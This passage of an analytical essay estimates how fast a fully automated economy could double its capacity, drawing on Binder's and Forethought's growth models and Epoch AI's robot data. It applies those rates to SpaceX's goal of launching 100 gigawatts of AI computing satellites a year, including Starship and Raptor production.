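Economists would object that a table of present supply is too pessimistic, because scarce inputs become expensive and engineers then find ways to avoid them. The best-tested example in space hardware is SpaceX's switch from krypton to argon as a thruster propellant. Argon atoms are lighter and harder to ionise than krypton atoms, and at the same pressure a tank holds only a tenth as much argon as xenon by mass, but SpaceX designed a thruster that works well with argon. The argon for one satellite costs about $10, according to steve.blog (2024), whose author owns an early flight unit of the thruster. SpaceX made the switch less than four years after its first batch of krypton-fuelled satellites in 2019, and has since launched thousands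 of satellites with the new thruster.

Switching to argon was easier than most substitutions, partly because gas companies already produced it in enormous quantities for welding and steelmaking. SpaceX also designed both the thruster and the satellite, so it could make room for a bigger tank, and it could test the new thruster on satellites it was prepared to lose.

Gallium arsenide cells have no qualified alternative to the germanium wafer at scale, as Turner writes, but this matters less if a satellite can use silicon cells instead. Even Rocket Lab, one of the few makers of gallium arsenide cells, introduced silicon arrays aimed at data centres in space in February 2026, according to Converge Digest's *Rocket Lab Introduces Silicon Solar Arrays to Target Gigawatt-Scale Space-Based Data Centers* (2026).

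High prices relieve shortages more slowly when buyers cannot substitute another material. The price of gallium more than tripled in about 15 months, but buyers outside China are still waiting for new plants. Machines can be harder to replace than materials. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that chipmakers use for the most advanced processors, and no second supplier has emerged despite years of strong demand.

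## How fast an automated industry could double its capacity

Rich economies consume about four fifths of what they produce and use most of the rest to replace worn-out equipment. They could build new factories faster, but they wouldn't have enough people to staff them. If AI and robots could do all the work, including making more robots, that obstacle would disappear. Owners could then put most of their output into new capacity, and growth would depend on how quickly machines, buildings and power plants can produce more of themselves. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, sets out this argument in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the work people can do, at a competitive cost.)

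Economists disagree about how far the argument holds. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) examines whether AI could make the world economy grow about ten times as fast and weighs nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks.

### A model with a construction lag

Imagine an economy whose only product is factories that make more factories. Each dollar of capital produces new capital at a rate a, in dollars per year, and the owners reinvest all of it. New capital starts work L years after they commit the resources. They paid for the factories opening today out of what their capital produced L years ago, so the capital stock K grows at

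dK/dt = a × K(t − L)

If K grows steadily at a rate g, it was smaller by a factor of e^(−gL) L years ago. Substituting this gives

g = a·e^(−gL)

and the doubling time is ln 2 / g. Suppose a is 1, which means that capital produces its own value in new capital every year. With no lag, g is 1 and doubling takes 0.69 years. With a one-year lag, g is 0.567 and doubling takes 1.22 years. Binder uses the same model in the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a longer series of posts. The table gives doubling times in years.

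| New capital per dollar per year (a) | No lag | 6-month lag | 1-year lag | 2-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.39 | 1.70 | 1.97 | 2.44 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 1.22 | 1.63 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 1.15 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.63 |

The faster an economy grows, the more a lag slows it. Making capital ten times as productive cuts the doubling time tenfold if there is no lag, but only threefold, from 1.22 years to 0.40, if there is a one-year lag.

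Real capital also wears out, and people consume part of what it makes. If a fraction d of capital wears out each year and a share s of output goes into new capital, the equation becomes

g = s·a·e^(−gL) − d

In Binder's data, equipment wears out at 10% to 20% a year and structures at 2% to 4%. With a = 1, a one-year lag and 10% wear, doubling takes 1.38 years if the owners reinvest everything, 2.5 years if they reinvest half, and 8.3 years if they reinvest a fifth, roughly today's share. Consumption therefore affects the doubling time much more than wear does.

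### How soon machines could pay for themselves

In their research note *The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025), Davidson and Hadshar expect growth in three stages. AI would first direct human workers, then robots would replace them, and eventually extremely small machines would do much of the building.

They think the first stage could raise physical output about tenfold. To get this figure, they multiply three factors and round the result: workers could become twice as productive, firms could become three times as productive, and the manual workforce could double as people left office jobs that AI had taken over. The factor for workers comes from studies of mostly manual jobs, in which someone three standard deviations above the mean (about one worker in 740) produces 1.6 to 1.9 times the average. For firms, they use two standard deviations, which gives 1.7 to 3.7 times the average.

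The three factors probably overlap. A productive firm may owe part of its lead to good workers or modern machines, and better instructions can't add equipment such as another furnace at a steelworks. Binder assumes a much smaller gain. In the data he uses, an American plant at the 90th percentile produces about 50% more from the same inputs than the average plant, and he thinks AI could close roughly a third of such gaps. The rest reflects pricing, location and measurement error.

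For the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar estimate that robots could double in number in about a year. American manufacturers produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. (The note gives these figures in billions, an obvious slip.) At that rate, they would take 2.1 years to produce as much capital as they already had. Davidson and Hadshar expect the savings from running factories day and night to outweigh the cost of labour, which this calculation leaves out. They also expect AI to raise productivity by a factor of two to four, so they estimate a doubling time of a year or less.

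The construction model gives a similar answer. The manufacturers' ratio gives *a* = 0.48, and the productivity gain raises it to between 0.96 and 1.9. With a one-year lag, doubling takes between 0.83 and 1.25 years. Without the productivity gain it takes two years, so the estimate depends heavily on how much AI can get out of existing machines. The ratio also covers only manufacturing, but new factories need electricity, and power plants take a lot of capital to build.

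Davidson and Hadshar also estimated how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times the hours and twice as productively would earn $240,000, so one costing $100,000 would pay for itself in five months. They lengthen this to between one and two years because the robots would soon need new factories, which cost more to build in a hurry. They then shorten it because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of a robot's cost. They give this estimate less weight than the other. It has a serious weakness, which is that it values every robot at today's wages, and those wages reflect a shortage of workers that tens of millions of robots would presumably end.

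The note's main text gives a doubling time of about a year, but an appendix gives "a few years, rather than months or decades" for early doublings.

Later doublings could be faster if robots became cheaper to make. Davidson and Hadshar collected learning curves from other industries, most of which needed between one and ten doublings of production to halve their costs. They guess that the growth rate of the robot population would double after every one to five doublings of that population. If it doubled after every three, and the first doubling took a year, then the first three doublings would take a year each, the next three six months each, and so on. Thirty doublings, enough to turn 100,000 robots into 100 trillion, would take about six years, and the next would take about nine hours. Davidson and Hadshar calculate that about 100 trillion humanoid robots could run on 5% of the sunlight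 that reaches the Earth.

*The Industrial Explosion* puts the shortest possible doubling time at days or weeks, because fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. In the comments on the forum version, a reader asked why evolution should have found the fastest possible rate. Davidson, a co-author, agreed that the true limit could be faster or slower.

A construction lag would interrupt this acceleration much earlier. If capital became a thousand times as productive but new factories still took six months to open, the doubling time in the model would be 27 days, compared with six hours if there were no lag.

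### Counting the whole supply chain

Binder's method includes the industries that supply the factories. Suppose an economy makes only steel and machines, and each new machine takes a ton of steel. It takes one machine to produce a ton of steel a year and another to produce one machine a year. Two machines can therefore make one more each year, a growth rate of 0.5 and a doubling time of 1.4 years. If producing the steel took three machines instead of one, the economy would need four machines to make one a year, and doubling would take twice as long.

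For the real economy, the first part of Binder's series uses the American government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 398 industries buys from the others. Binder combines them with data on each industry's buildings and equipment. The condition for steady growth is

(I − A − D)·x = g·B·x

The vector x lists the output of every industry, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves x unchanged. For each dollar of an industry's output, A lists the goods it uses up, D lists the goods that replace its worn-out capital, and B lists the capital it needs. The left side is the output that remains after production and replacement, and the right side is the new capital required to grow at rate g. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the highest rate at which all the industries can grow together.

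The table gives the resulting doubling times in years. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it and adds one more.

| Assumption added | Plants run as they do today | Day and night, with stops for upkeep | No stops at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Robots and computers cost money | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Mining and energy need twice the capital | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
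| New capital takes time to start work | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

The construction lags in the table average six months for structures and one month for equipment. Raising the average for structures to two years would make the doubling time about 1.4 years for plants that run day and night, before accounting for any consumption or extra mining costs. Switching the economy to solar power with four hours of battery storage gives a similar doubling time of 1.5 years.

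Labour costs make little difference to the doubling time at Binder's central prices of $30,000 for a robot body and $425,000 for a server and its share of a data centre. Binder assumes that one server can replace over 100 workers, which depends on an estimate of the brain's computing power whose plausible range covers a factor of 10,000. Doubling takes 1.5 years if robots and computing cost ten times as much, but given that range, a tenfold increase may not be a severe enough test. Binder acknowledged in a comment that computing a thousand times as expensive could slow growth a lot, but he expected the cost to fall quickly.

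The calculation also ignores foreign trade and assumes that production methods stay fixed. The second assumption may be too pessimistic. In the third part of the series, Binder removes offices and other things that only human workers need, makes machines cheaper and less durable, and brings back older methods that used more labour and less equipment. For example, a 1947 steel mill might suit an economy with cheap robots better than a modern one because it needed less machinery per ton. These changes reduce the doubling time to four to eight months, before accounting for savings and resource costs. Binder calls this part a "grab bag" of uncertain effects.

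The Forethought and Binder estimates of about a year are not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting the ratio of output to capital, Davidson commented on Binder's drafts, and the two calculations use related government data. Binder also ran the free-labour calculation for 18 industrial countries. Excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose data had problems, the typical result was close to the American one, so the figure is unlikely to be peculiar to the United States.

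Vasco Grilo, a blogger, thinks Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence about how likely it is (Grilo 2026, in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*). This is fair, because every row of the table assumes full automation. Binder thinks economists who forecast slow growth are implicitly forecasting that full automation will not happen, and he concedes that they may be right.

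### Robot production today

Actual robot factories grow more slowly than either calculation suggests. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report from the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates production of five kinds of robot.

| Kind of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of output |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
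| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

The average doubling time is about three years. Denain and Rivière don't trust the trend for humanoid robots, because output is tiny and most buyers want them for research or publicity.

To see how much faster production could grow, Denain and Rivière looked at sudden increases in demand, mostly in wartime. In the Second World War, the growth of American fighter aircraft production rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold a year. In the cases they consider most comparable, the yearly growth factor was multiplied by 1.4 to 2.2. A kind of robot whose output doubles every three years grows 1.26-fold a year. Multiplying that by 1.4 gives 1.76, or a doubling time of 15 months. They expect doubling times of 10 to 16 months for established kinds of robot and five to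 eight months for four-legged ones.

This method gives a high estimate even for an industry that had not been growing, because multiplying its growth factor by 1.4 would make it double in about two years. The result therefore depends mainly on whether a robot boom would resemble a war economy. Private demand for a robot that could replace a worker might be larger than any army's demand, but companies can't order car plants to switch products, as a wartime government can.

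Growth would also start late because factories must first be built or converted. Denain and Rivière estimate that building a robot factory would take six to nine months in China and more than two years in most Western countries. Converting a car plant takes six to ten months.

The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement at a joint. Factories make about three million planetary reducers and about two million cycloidal reducers a year, and a humanoid robot uses six of the first type and four of the second. That is enough for 500,000 humanoids a year, about 30 times the 2025 output, but only if humanoid makers get all of the reducers. Robots with very dexterous hands might need three times as many reducers.

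Manufacturers can expand reducer production because it needs neither clean rooms nor the tolerances of chipmaking. Denain and Rivière think that if demand jumped at the end of 2027, the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible, and more than 15 million possible only if things went unusually well. They assume ordinary people run the factories and leave out robots that help build robots, so these figures are of little use for the years after 2030.

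### What could delay the first doubling

Binder's doubling time of about a year applies to an economy that has already shifted to heavy industry. Machinery would make up 17% of its output, compared with 1% today, and construction nearly 20%, compared with 5%. The second part of his series models how the American economy could make that shift without reducing anyone's consumption. Machinery and metal production would double within months, because they start so small. Electricity and other utilities, which Binder treats as the best single measure of the economy's size, would take longest.

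If plants ran day and night, new capital took six months to come into use, and half of output went into investment, utilities would take 4.3 years to double and 2.3 more to double again. With a one-year lag and 30% invested, the first doubling would take 6.7 years. Investing more than about 70% of output hardly helps, because the industries that make capital goods can't expand any faster.

Even these lags may be too short for the early years. Binder estimated lags industry by industry but left out order backlogs, which run to several years for turbines and transformers, and assumed that AI would eliminate all regulatory delays. A company that wants a turbine in the first year would have to wait or pay another buyer for its place in the queue, though backlogs shouldn't last once the economy has adjusted.

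Mines are also slow to open. A critic commenting on the forum version of *The Industrial Explosion* cited typical times of over a decade to find and assess a deposit, 1.8 years for planning and permits, and 2.6 years for construction. Davidson asked how much of this was bureaucracy, and how much faster mines could open if robots worked day and night. He also argued that a three-year lead time doesn't prevent yearly doubling, because each three-year round of building could make mining capacity eight times as large while robots doubled every year.

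Davidson's reply works for later doublings, when companies can start mines years ahead of demand. Binder puts mining at only about 1% of output, so companies could afford to build far more mining capacity than they needed at the time. The reply doesn't help with the first doubling, because a mine started in the first year would open too late. Until new mines opened, growth would have to rely on existing mines, scrap and stockpiles.

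Binder expects permits and other regulation to slow the build-out but not stop it, because a state that refused robots would lose the business to a neighbour that accepted them. Such competition between states is a good reason to doubt a permanent ban, but it doesn't make the first power plant open sooner, and a grid that crosses several states needs permission from all of them.

Chip production may be harder to scale than it appears in Binder's tables. A reader commented on the first part of his series that doubling advanced chip production every year might be the main obstacle. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital such an economy needs, and that companies could compensate for long lead times by building more capacity. He also acknowledged that a bottleneck could be hidden inside one of his larger industries. Any such table has this weakness, because a single row may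 include both a lithography machine that only one company makes and other semiconductor equipment that can't replace it.

### What could slow later doublings

Some limits would appear only after the economy had grown several times over. Binder argues that if robots could do 19 out of 20 tasks, people could all move to the remaining one, so output could grow twentyfold (a little over four doublings) before workers ran short. The argument assumes that most people could learn the remaining task, which seems reasonable for inspecting parts but less so for repairing chipmaking machines.

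Energy would limit growth sooner if the economy ran on today's solar panels. Another reader of Forethought's note pointed out that a panel takes one to four years to generate as much energy as it took to make. The shortest possible doubling time is 0.69 times this payback time, because each new panel starts supplying energy at once. The reader had concluded that a solar-powered factory couldn't copy itself faster than the full payback time.

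In the fourth part of his series, Binder gives a payback time of about 1.6 years for solar generation with today's methods, counting all the inputs. His solar-powered economy would double in 1.4 years. He thinks engineers could greatly shorten these times by making thin, cheap panels that last only a year. With storage and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, such a system might generate the energy used to make it in about ten days and double in 16, including its factories and the time to build them. The design uses perovskite tandem cells, which nobody yet produces at scale, and the calculation allows for decades of engineering progress. Binder presents the 16-day figure as a limit on energy production alone, and he thinks robots and chips might be harder to multiply.

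Some raw materials would become scarce. Binder estimates that building the capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the world's oil reserves. The world would have to switch to coal, gas, nuclear or solar power, or make oil from something else.

Copper would last longer. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the capital stock means mining about as much again. Binder calculates that the poorest ore in use would then contain 0.37% copper, compared with about 0.5% in ore mined today. In an economy ten times as large, the poorest ore would contain 0.15%. At about 0.1%, copper stops forming separate minerals, and extracting it might take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Long before then, manufacturers would probably use aluminium for most wiring, because it is far more abundant, although the wires have to be thicker.

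The fast doublings that Davidson and Hadshar expect later also depend on learning, which takes physical trials. A commenter suggested that highly intelligent AI would need fewer robots to learn how to halve their cost. Davidson replied that it might learn ten times as much from each robot, but that this would be a one-time gain, after which costs would fall along the same curve as before. Neither dealt with the time that trials take. Engineers need a year to check that a bearing lasts a year, unless they can find a shorter test that predicts the result. The learning curves come mostly from industries whose production doubled over years, so they can't show whether costs would fall as quickly if production doubled every few weeks.

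Demand might limit growth before materials do. One of Binder's readers asked who would want a new car every other day. Binder's essay partially answers this by noting that bringing everyone up to the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or over three doublings. After that, he expects competition between countries to sustain growth. If two equal economies can each grow at a rate of 0.8 a year, and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half, the first will be more than twice as large as the second after two years.

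Competition might lead governments to keep building, but private investors would still need customers. Davidson acknowledged in the forum discussion that his estimate assumes owners reinvest all their output, and that doublings would take five times as long if people kept consuming 80% of it.

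## Estimating space hardware output after transformative AI

SpaceX's plan to launch 100 gigawatts of AI computing satellites a year is a convenient test for these growth rates because the company has given the satellites' approximate weight. At the planned 100 kilowatts per metric ton, they would weigh a million tons a year, about 480 times the mass of the satellites its Redmond factory builds now. Starship would have to fly 10,000 times a year, or once every 53 minutes, if it carried 100 tons each time. SpaceX's registration statement gives the number of launches only as "thousands".

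### The goal and its critics

SpaceX's first published design is heavier per kilowatt than the goal requires. *Starmind*, SpaceX's web page about the planned constellation, says the AI1 satellite supplies an average of 120 kilowatts of computing and achieves 70 kilowatts per ton. At that ratio, satellites supplying 100 gigawatts would weigh 1.4 million tons and take 14,300 flights to launch. SpaceX would have to build about 830,000 of them a year, each with a wingspan of 70 metres.

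The goal of launching 100 gigawatts a year is also large compared with the planned constellation. SpaceX wants permission for up to one million AI satellites, which a factory making 830,000 a year would build in 14 months. If each lasted five years, replacements would then take only 200,000 a year, or 24 gigawatts. Launching 100 gigawatts every year makes sense only if regulators allow several million satellites or later models are several times as powerful. SpaceX does expect later models to be more powerful.

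The timetable is very short. *SpaceX unveils 11-million-square-foot Gigasat factory* (Uko, 2026) reports that SpaceX aims to build one gigawatt a year by late 2027 and that Musk thinks 100 gigawatts may be possible by 2030. Going from Redmond's present output to a million tons in four years would require doubling output every 5.4 months. Musk said in August that Starship could be launching at least once a day "probably a year from now" (Fortune, 2026). It has flown every 58 days on average since May. One launch a day would be more than five times what the FAA now allows at Starbase and Pad 39A combined.

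Scientific American's *SpaceX's targeted $1.75-trillion valuation rests on engineering that hasn't happened yet* cites several outside experts who doubt the plan. George Sowers, a former aerospace executive at the Colorado School of Mines, worries about Starship's repeated engine failures. Jonathan McDowell thinks SpaceX will make Starship work, but later than some of its fans expect. He is more concerned about satellites failing in orbit and becoming "space mines". A 1% failure rate among 830,000 satellites would leave 8,300 dead ones every year, nearly as many as all the broadband satellites Starlink operates today.

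Hugh Lewis, an astronautics professor at the University of Birmingham, says that the AI satellites would be bigger targets than Starlink's and that their cooling systems could fail in more ways. He also asks how SpaceX could keep a million satellites safe when it has had to lower the orbits of about 4,500 to reduce the risk of collisions. Lowering them could equally be a sign that SpaceX manages the risk well, but doing so again becomes harder as orbits fill up.

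Caleb Henry of Quilty Space is more favourable, and thinks that even if Musk misses his goal by half or more, SpaceX will have done something nobody else can. That may be true, but SpaceX could be far ahead of its competitors and still be decades from a million tons a year.

### Earlier estimates

Few published estimates apply industrial growth rates to satellites or launches. One is the post *A Moore's Law for Space* by LeoLabs, a company that tracks objects in orbit. LeoLabs argues that the number of satellites launched will probably keep doubling every two years if Amazon and the Chinese operators carry out their plans. At that rate, a 480-fold increase takes about 18 years. The projection isn't based on automation, and such trends can pause, as Starlink's production has since August 2025.

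In their notes on robot production, Denain and Rivière use satellites as a comparison, listing them among the more distant examples of industries that grew quickly.

Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that almost nobody estimates how long a particular technology would take to build after AI can do human work. It cites the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who expects AIs to invent things like near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two of reaching that point. The essay proposes that forecasters define one technology precisely, state what AI can do, and then estimate the time or resources needed. The only public example it gives of all three steps is Binder's design for a fast-growing solar power system. It also mentions an older study of self-replicating space probes, in which Armstrong and Sandberg made no assumptions about AI.

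The projections below apply the same steps to SpaceX's goal. They assume that from year zero, AI and robots can do all the work in factories, in mines and on building sites. The calculations are new, but they use growth rates from Binder, Forethought and others, none of whom has published those rates as forecasts for space hardware.

### Nine doublings

The starting level is fairly well established. SpaceX (2026) told investors in August that it had put 1,041 tons into orbit on 78 launches in the first half of the year, or about 2,080 tons a year. Redmond builds about 2,093 tons of satellites a year. The two figures should not match exactly, because some of the cargo belonged to customers, but they are close enough to use one baseline for both. On the same call, Musk said Falcon delivers roughly 2,500 tons a year, which is a fifth more than the rate in the first half of 2026.

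The time to reach the goal is

years = delay + doubling time × log2(target ÷ (start × gain))

where the delay is the time before new factories open, and the gain is any one-off increase in output from running existing factories better. With no delay and no gain, going from 2,093 tons to a million takes 8.9 doublings. That is about nine years if output doubles every year. It is 27 years at the three-year average for robots today, and 34 at the 3.8 years in which Starlink's unit output doubled between 2020 and 2025.

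The next table starts from a central case in which output doubles every year after a two-year delay, about the time it takes to build a factory in most Western countries. Each row changes one input.

| Change to the central case | Years to reach the target |
|---|---|
| None | 10.9 |
| Output doubles every 6 months | 6.5 |
| Output doubles every 2 years | 19.8 |
| Output doubles every 3 years | 28.7 |
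| No delay | 8.9 |
| Four-year delay | 12.9 |
| One-off tenfold gain | 7.6 |
| Starting output twice as high | 9.9 |
| Satellites supply 70 kilowatts per ton | 11.4 |
| Target of 10 gigawatts a year | 7.6 |
| Target of 10 million tons a year | 14.2 |

The doubling time matters far more than anything else in the table. Lengthening it from one year to three adds almost 18 years, while doubling the starting output saves just one year. If output keeps doubling every year, reaching the 10 million tons a year that Musk told investors SpaceX might ultimately launch takes only 3.3 years longer than reaching one million.

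The tenfold gain is Forethought's estimate of what people could produce with AI directing their work. It removes 3.3 doublings, though the table applies it immediately. It probably overstates what better management could do at Redmond, because SpaceX already runs the line at a high rate and AI direction would not fix a shortage of parts such as lasers. If the gain were threefold, the goal would take 9.3 years.

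Annual doubling is also optimistic for the early years. In Binder's model, electricity generation takes about four years to double the first time, and an economy reinvesting half its output later doubles every 20 months. If satellite production grew only as fast as that economy, 8.9 doublings would take about 17 and a half years, hardly less than at Starlink's past rate of growth by mass. Full automation would therefore bring the goal forward only if satellites took a growing share of the economy, as they have since 2019.

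### Rockets and engines

Satellites have to be launched, so we need the same calculation for Starship. The table uses the reuse formula for 10,000 flights a year. It starts from six ships (Starship's upper stage) a year, SpaceX's best rate so far, and 130 Raptors a year, the minimum that the 2026 flights imply. Satellites need 8.9 doublings in every row.

| Flights per vehicle | New ships a year | Doublings needed | New Raptors a year | Doublings needed | Furthest behind |
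|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for both stages | 10,000 | 10.7 | 390,000 | 11.6 | Raptors |
| 10 for boosters, 1 for ships | 10,000 | 10.7 | 93,000 | 9.5 | ships |
| 10 for both stages | 1,000 | 7.4 | 39,000 | 8.2 | satellites |
| 100 for both stages | 100 | 4.1 | 3,900 | 4.9 | satellites |

If production of engines, ships and satellites doubled at the same pace, engines or ships would limit the programme until SpaceX reused its vehicles several times. Ships would keep up with satellites if each flew at least four times, and Raptors would keep up if both stages averaged about six flights. The engine figure is uncertain because 130 Raptors a year is a minimum. If SpaceX can build one a day, two or three flights per vehicle would be enough for the engines.

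In the near term, ships are the more likely constraint. Six ships that each fly once with 100 tons can launch 600 tons a year, less than a third of what the Redmond factory makes. Falcon 9 launches today's satellites, but it can't carry the V3, on which SpaceX plans to base the AI satellites.

The size of the fleet SpaceX needs also depends on how quickly it can refly each vehicle. The shortest interval between two flights of the same Starship booster so far is 131 days. At that pace, 10,000 flights a year would take about 3,600 boosters and as many ships, no matter how long each vehicle lasted. If the fleet had doubled every year, SpaceX would have built half of it in the last year, including 70,000 Raptors. Engine production would have to double 9.1 times from today's rate to reach that level, again slightly more than satellite production would. If each vehicle could fly once a week, 192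 boosters and 192 ships would be enough.

SpaceX may soon provide some evidence on how many times a ship can fly. Gene (2026), in *Elon Musk is already planning a bigger Starship*, reports that Ship 42, which the launch tower caught in November, could fly again within weeks. One quick reflight would be encouraging, but SpaceX would need to repeat it with many ships before anyone could assume ten flights per ship, let alone 100.

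A larger rocket could also reduce the number of flights and engines needed. The same report says that the next version, V4, will have nine engines on the ship instead of six. The ship will be about 70 metres long and hold over 60% more propellant, according to Wall (2026), in *Elon Musk says SpaceX’s Starship, already the largest rocket on Earth*. If its cargo also rose by 60% and the booster kept its 33 engines, a million tons would take 6,250 flights, and SpaceX would need a third fewer engines per ton. But SpaceX would have to learn to build another design, and the count of flights per vehicle would restart at zero.

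### Growing the industry or converting a larger one

The calculations so far are based on satellite production growing from its present level, but a small industry can grow much faster if it takes over buildings, machines and workers from a larger one. The world's carmakers produce about 154 million tons of vehicles a year, so a million tons of satellites would be less than 1% of that. If carmakers could switch even a few plants to satellites, output would depend much more on the speed of conversion than on Redmond's present production.

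SpaceX's data centres show how quickly a company can grow by drawing on an existing industry. Their computing capacity rose from 400 megawatts to 1.4 gigawatts in the year to June 2026, a doubling time of under seven months. SpaceX bought most of the equipment from companies that already made it in volume. In the second quarter of 2026, $15.8 billion of SpaceX's $18.4 billion in capital spending went to AI computing.

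Binder expects the same thing to happen across the economy. Investors would outbid other buyers for machinery and construction workers, and underused factories would increase production because prices of physical goods rose. Satellite makers could benefit, but they would be bidding against companies that make robots, chips and power plants. If an economy can double in a year or two, using a machine tool to make satellites means giving up the factories it could have helped to build. Makers of AI satellites would outbid these companies only if computing were clearly cheaper in orbit than on the ground, or if a government wanted the satellites for other reasons.

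Wars offer the best evidence on conversion. The next table shows how long a 480-fold increase would take at yearly growth rates from cases that Denain and Rivière collected.

| Case | Output multiplied each year by | Years to 480 times |
|---|---|---|
| American and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.7 | 12 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.91 | 9.5 |
| American fighter aircraft, Second World War | 2.8 | 6 |
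| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | 4.65 | 4 |

These results are probably too optimistic for satellites, since few factories sustain wartime growth through a 480-fold increase in output. Multiplying Starlink's yearly growth from 2020 to 2025 by 1.4 to 2.2, as Denain and Rivière do for robots, puts that increase at 6 to 12 years by number of satellites, or 5 to 9 years by mass.

Floor space gives another way to estimate conversion. SpaceX's 700,000 or so square feet in Redmond and Woodinville produce around three kilograms of satellites per square foot a year. At that rate, the 11-million-square-foot Gigasat factory would produce about 33,000 tons a year, or 2.3 gigawatts of AI1 satellites, which is more than enough for the late 2027 target of one gigawatt. Car factories make about 0.1 vehicles per square foot a year, according to Denain and Rivière, which is equivalent to 160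 kilograms. At that rate, the same building would produce 1.8 million tons a year, more than the full goal requires even at 70 kilowatts per ton.

SpaceX may therefore already be planning a large enough building for its final goal, but it would have to use the space about 30 times as productively as it does now, or 43 times at 70 kilowatts per ton. The comparison understates Redmond's productivity, because Redmond makes most of its own components and has some floor space not yet in use, whereas a car plant buys many finished parts. Still, much of the difference would have to come from a faster assembly line, and carmakers have the most relevant experience.

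### What is hard to convert

Car plants could plausibly take over much of the metalwork, wiring and final assembly. Denain and Rivière cite a Ford plant in Louisville that switched from petrol to electric vehicles in eight to ten months, though the new product was still a car. Ford's bomber plant at Willow Run took about 18 months to go from its first bombers to building one an hour. Adding the two periods gives a little over two years for a car plant to become a fast satellite line, if the design works and parts are available.

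SpaceX's AI1 satellite has not flown yet, and the company says such satellites will initially need about five times the solar power of a V3, as well as much larger radiators. SpaceX expects the first launches as early as 2028, according to its registration statement, although Musk said in August that they would start next year. Copying an assembly line across ten factories before the design is proven in orbit would repeat any fault in every factory's satellites. AI could simulate the radiators and check the drawings, but some problems appear only after months of heating, cooling and radiation. Cautious managers would therefore run a small fleet for a year before committing to mass production, a delay that automation would not shorten.

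Specialised parts are a second obstacle. SpaceX describes each AI satellite as essentially one of Nvidia's NVL72 computers, which link 72 processors. Making 830,000 satellites a year would therefore take 60 million processors, and a car plant can't be converted to make them. The satellites would also need at least 100 gigawatts of solar cells a year, ten times the planned output of the cell factory in Bastrop. Silicon cells should be easier to get in such numbers than processors or lasers, because a large industry makes them.

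The United States had almost no synthetic rubber industry to convert, and building one took four years even with generous government funding and wartime urgency. Laser terminals and rocket test stands are similar because their factories exist but are tiny compared with the goal. Slow parts weaken the argument for conversion but don't refute it. If each of these lines took four years to build up from almost nothing, these parts would delay satellites even if the assembly plants were ready sooner, but the satellites would still arrive well before the 10.9 years of the central case.

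Launch sites may be harder still. At one flight a day from each pad, 10,000 flights a year would need 27 pads, and SpaceX is building or fitting out a handful in Texas and Florida. The flights would use about 50 million tons of propellant a year. Making the oxygen would take roughly 30 plants, each producing 3,500 tons a day. Robots could build all this, and the methane would be well under 1% of world natural gas production. But regulators would have to allow 145 times as many launches as they now allow at Starbase and Pad 39A, and launches would close airspace or sea lanes almost every hour.

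Binder's argument that bans on automation would only move the business elsewhere is weaker for launches. A rocket needs open sea or empty land under its path, and American law restricts the export of rocket technology, so SpaceX couldn't simply move to a more permissive country. It could launch from platforms at sea, but would have to develop them.

### How long a baseline stays useful

Current production sets the starting level of any forecast and constrains the first few years, because almost everything factories make in that time will come from equipment that companies have already built or ordered. It is little help in predicting output after that. The table shows yearly satellite output starting at 2,093 tons, with no growth for the first two years and three different doubling times afterwards.

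| Years after full automation | Doubling every year | Doubling every 2 years | Doubling every 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4,200 tons | 3,000 tons | 2,600 tons |
| 5 | 16,700 tons | 5,900 tons | 4,200 tons |
| 10 | 536,000 tons | 33,500 tons | 13,300 tons |

After three years, the fastest and slowest cases differ by a factor of 1.6, so a twofold error in the starting level would matter more than the choice of doubling time. After ten years, they differ by a factor of 40. More precise figures from Redmond would not narrow that gap, because it depends on how quickly automated factories can produce more factories, which no satellite plant has ever done.

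The starting level may also be out of date, because the calculations use 2026 production and transformative AI may arrive years later. If SpaceX had reached one gigawatt a year by then, at 100 kilowatts per ton, only 6.6 doublings would remain, and at 10 gigawatts only 3.3. For a forecaster who expects transformative AI in the 2030s, whether the Gigasat factory meets its first target matters more than whether Redmond makes 70 satellites a week or 78.

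For the later years, a detailed table of what satellites require from other industries would be more useful than another growth curve. Binder notes that the economist Wassily Leontief used such tables in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. The tables Binder uses are too broad to show laser terminals or Raptor engines separately. Someone with SpaceX's parts lists and its suppliers' lead times could make a much better estimate.
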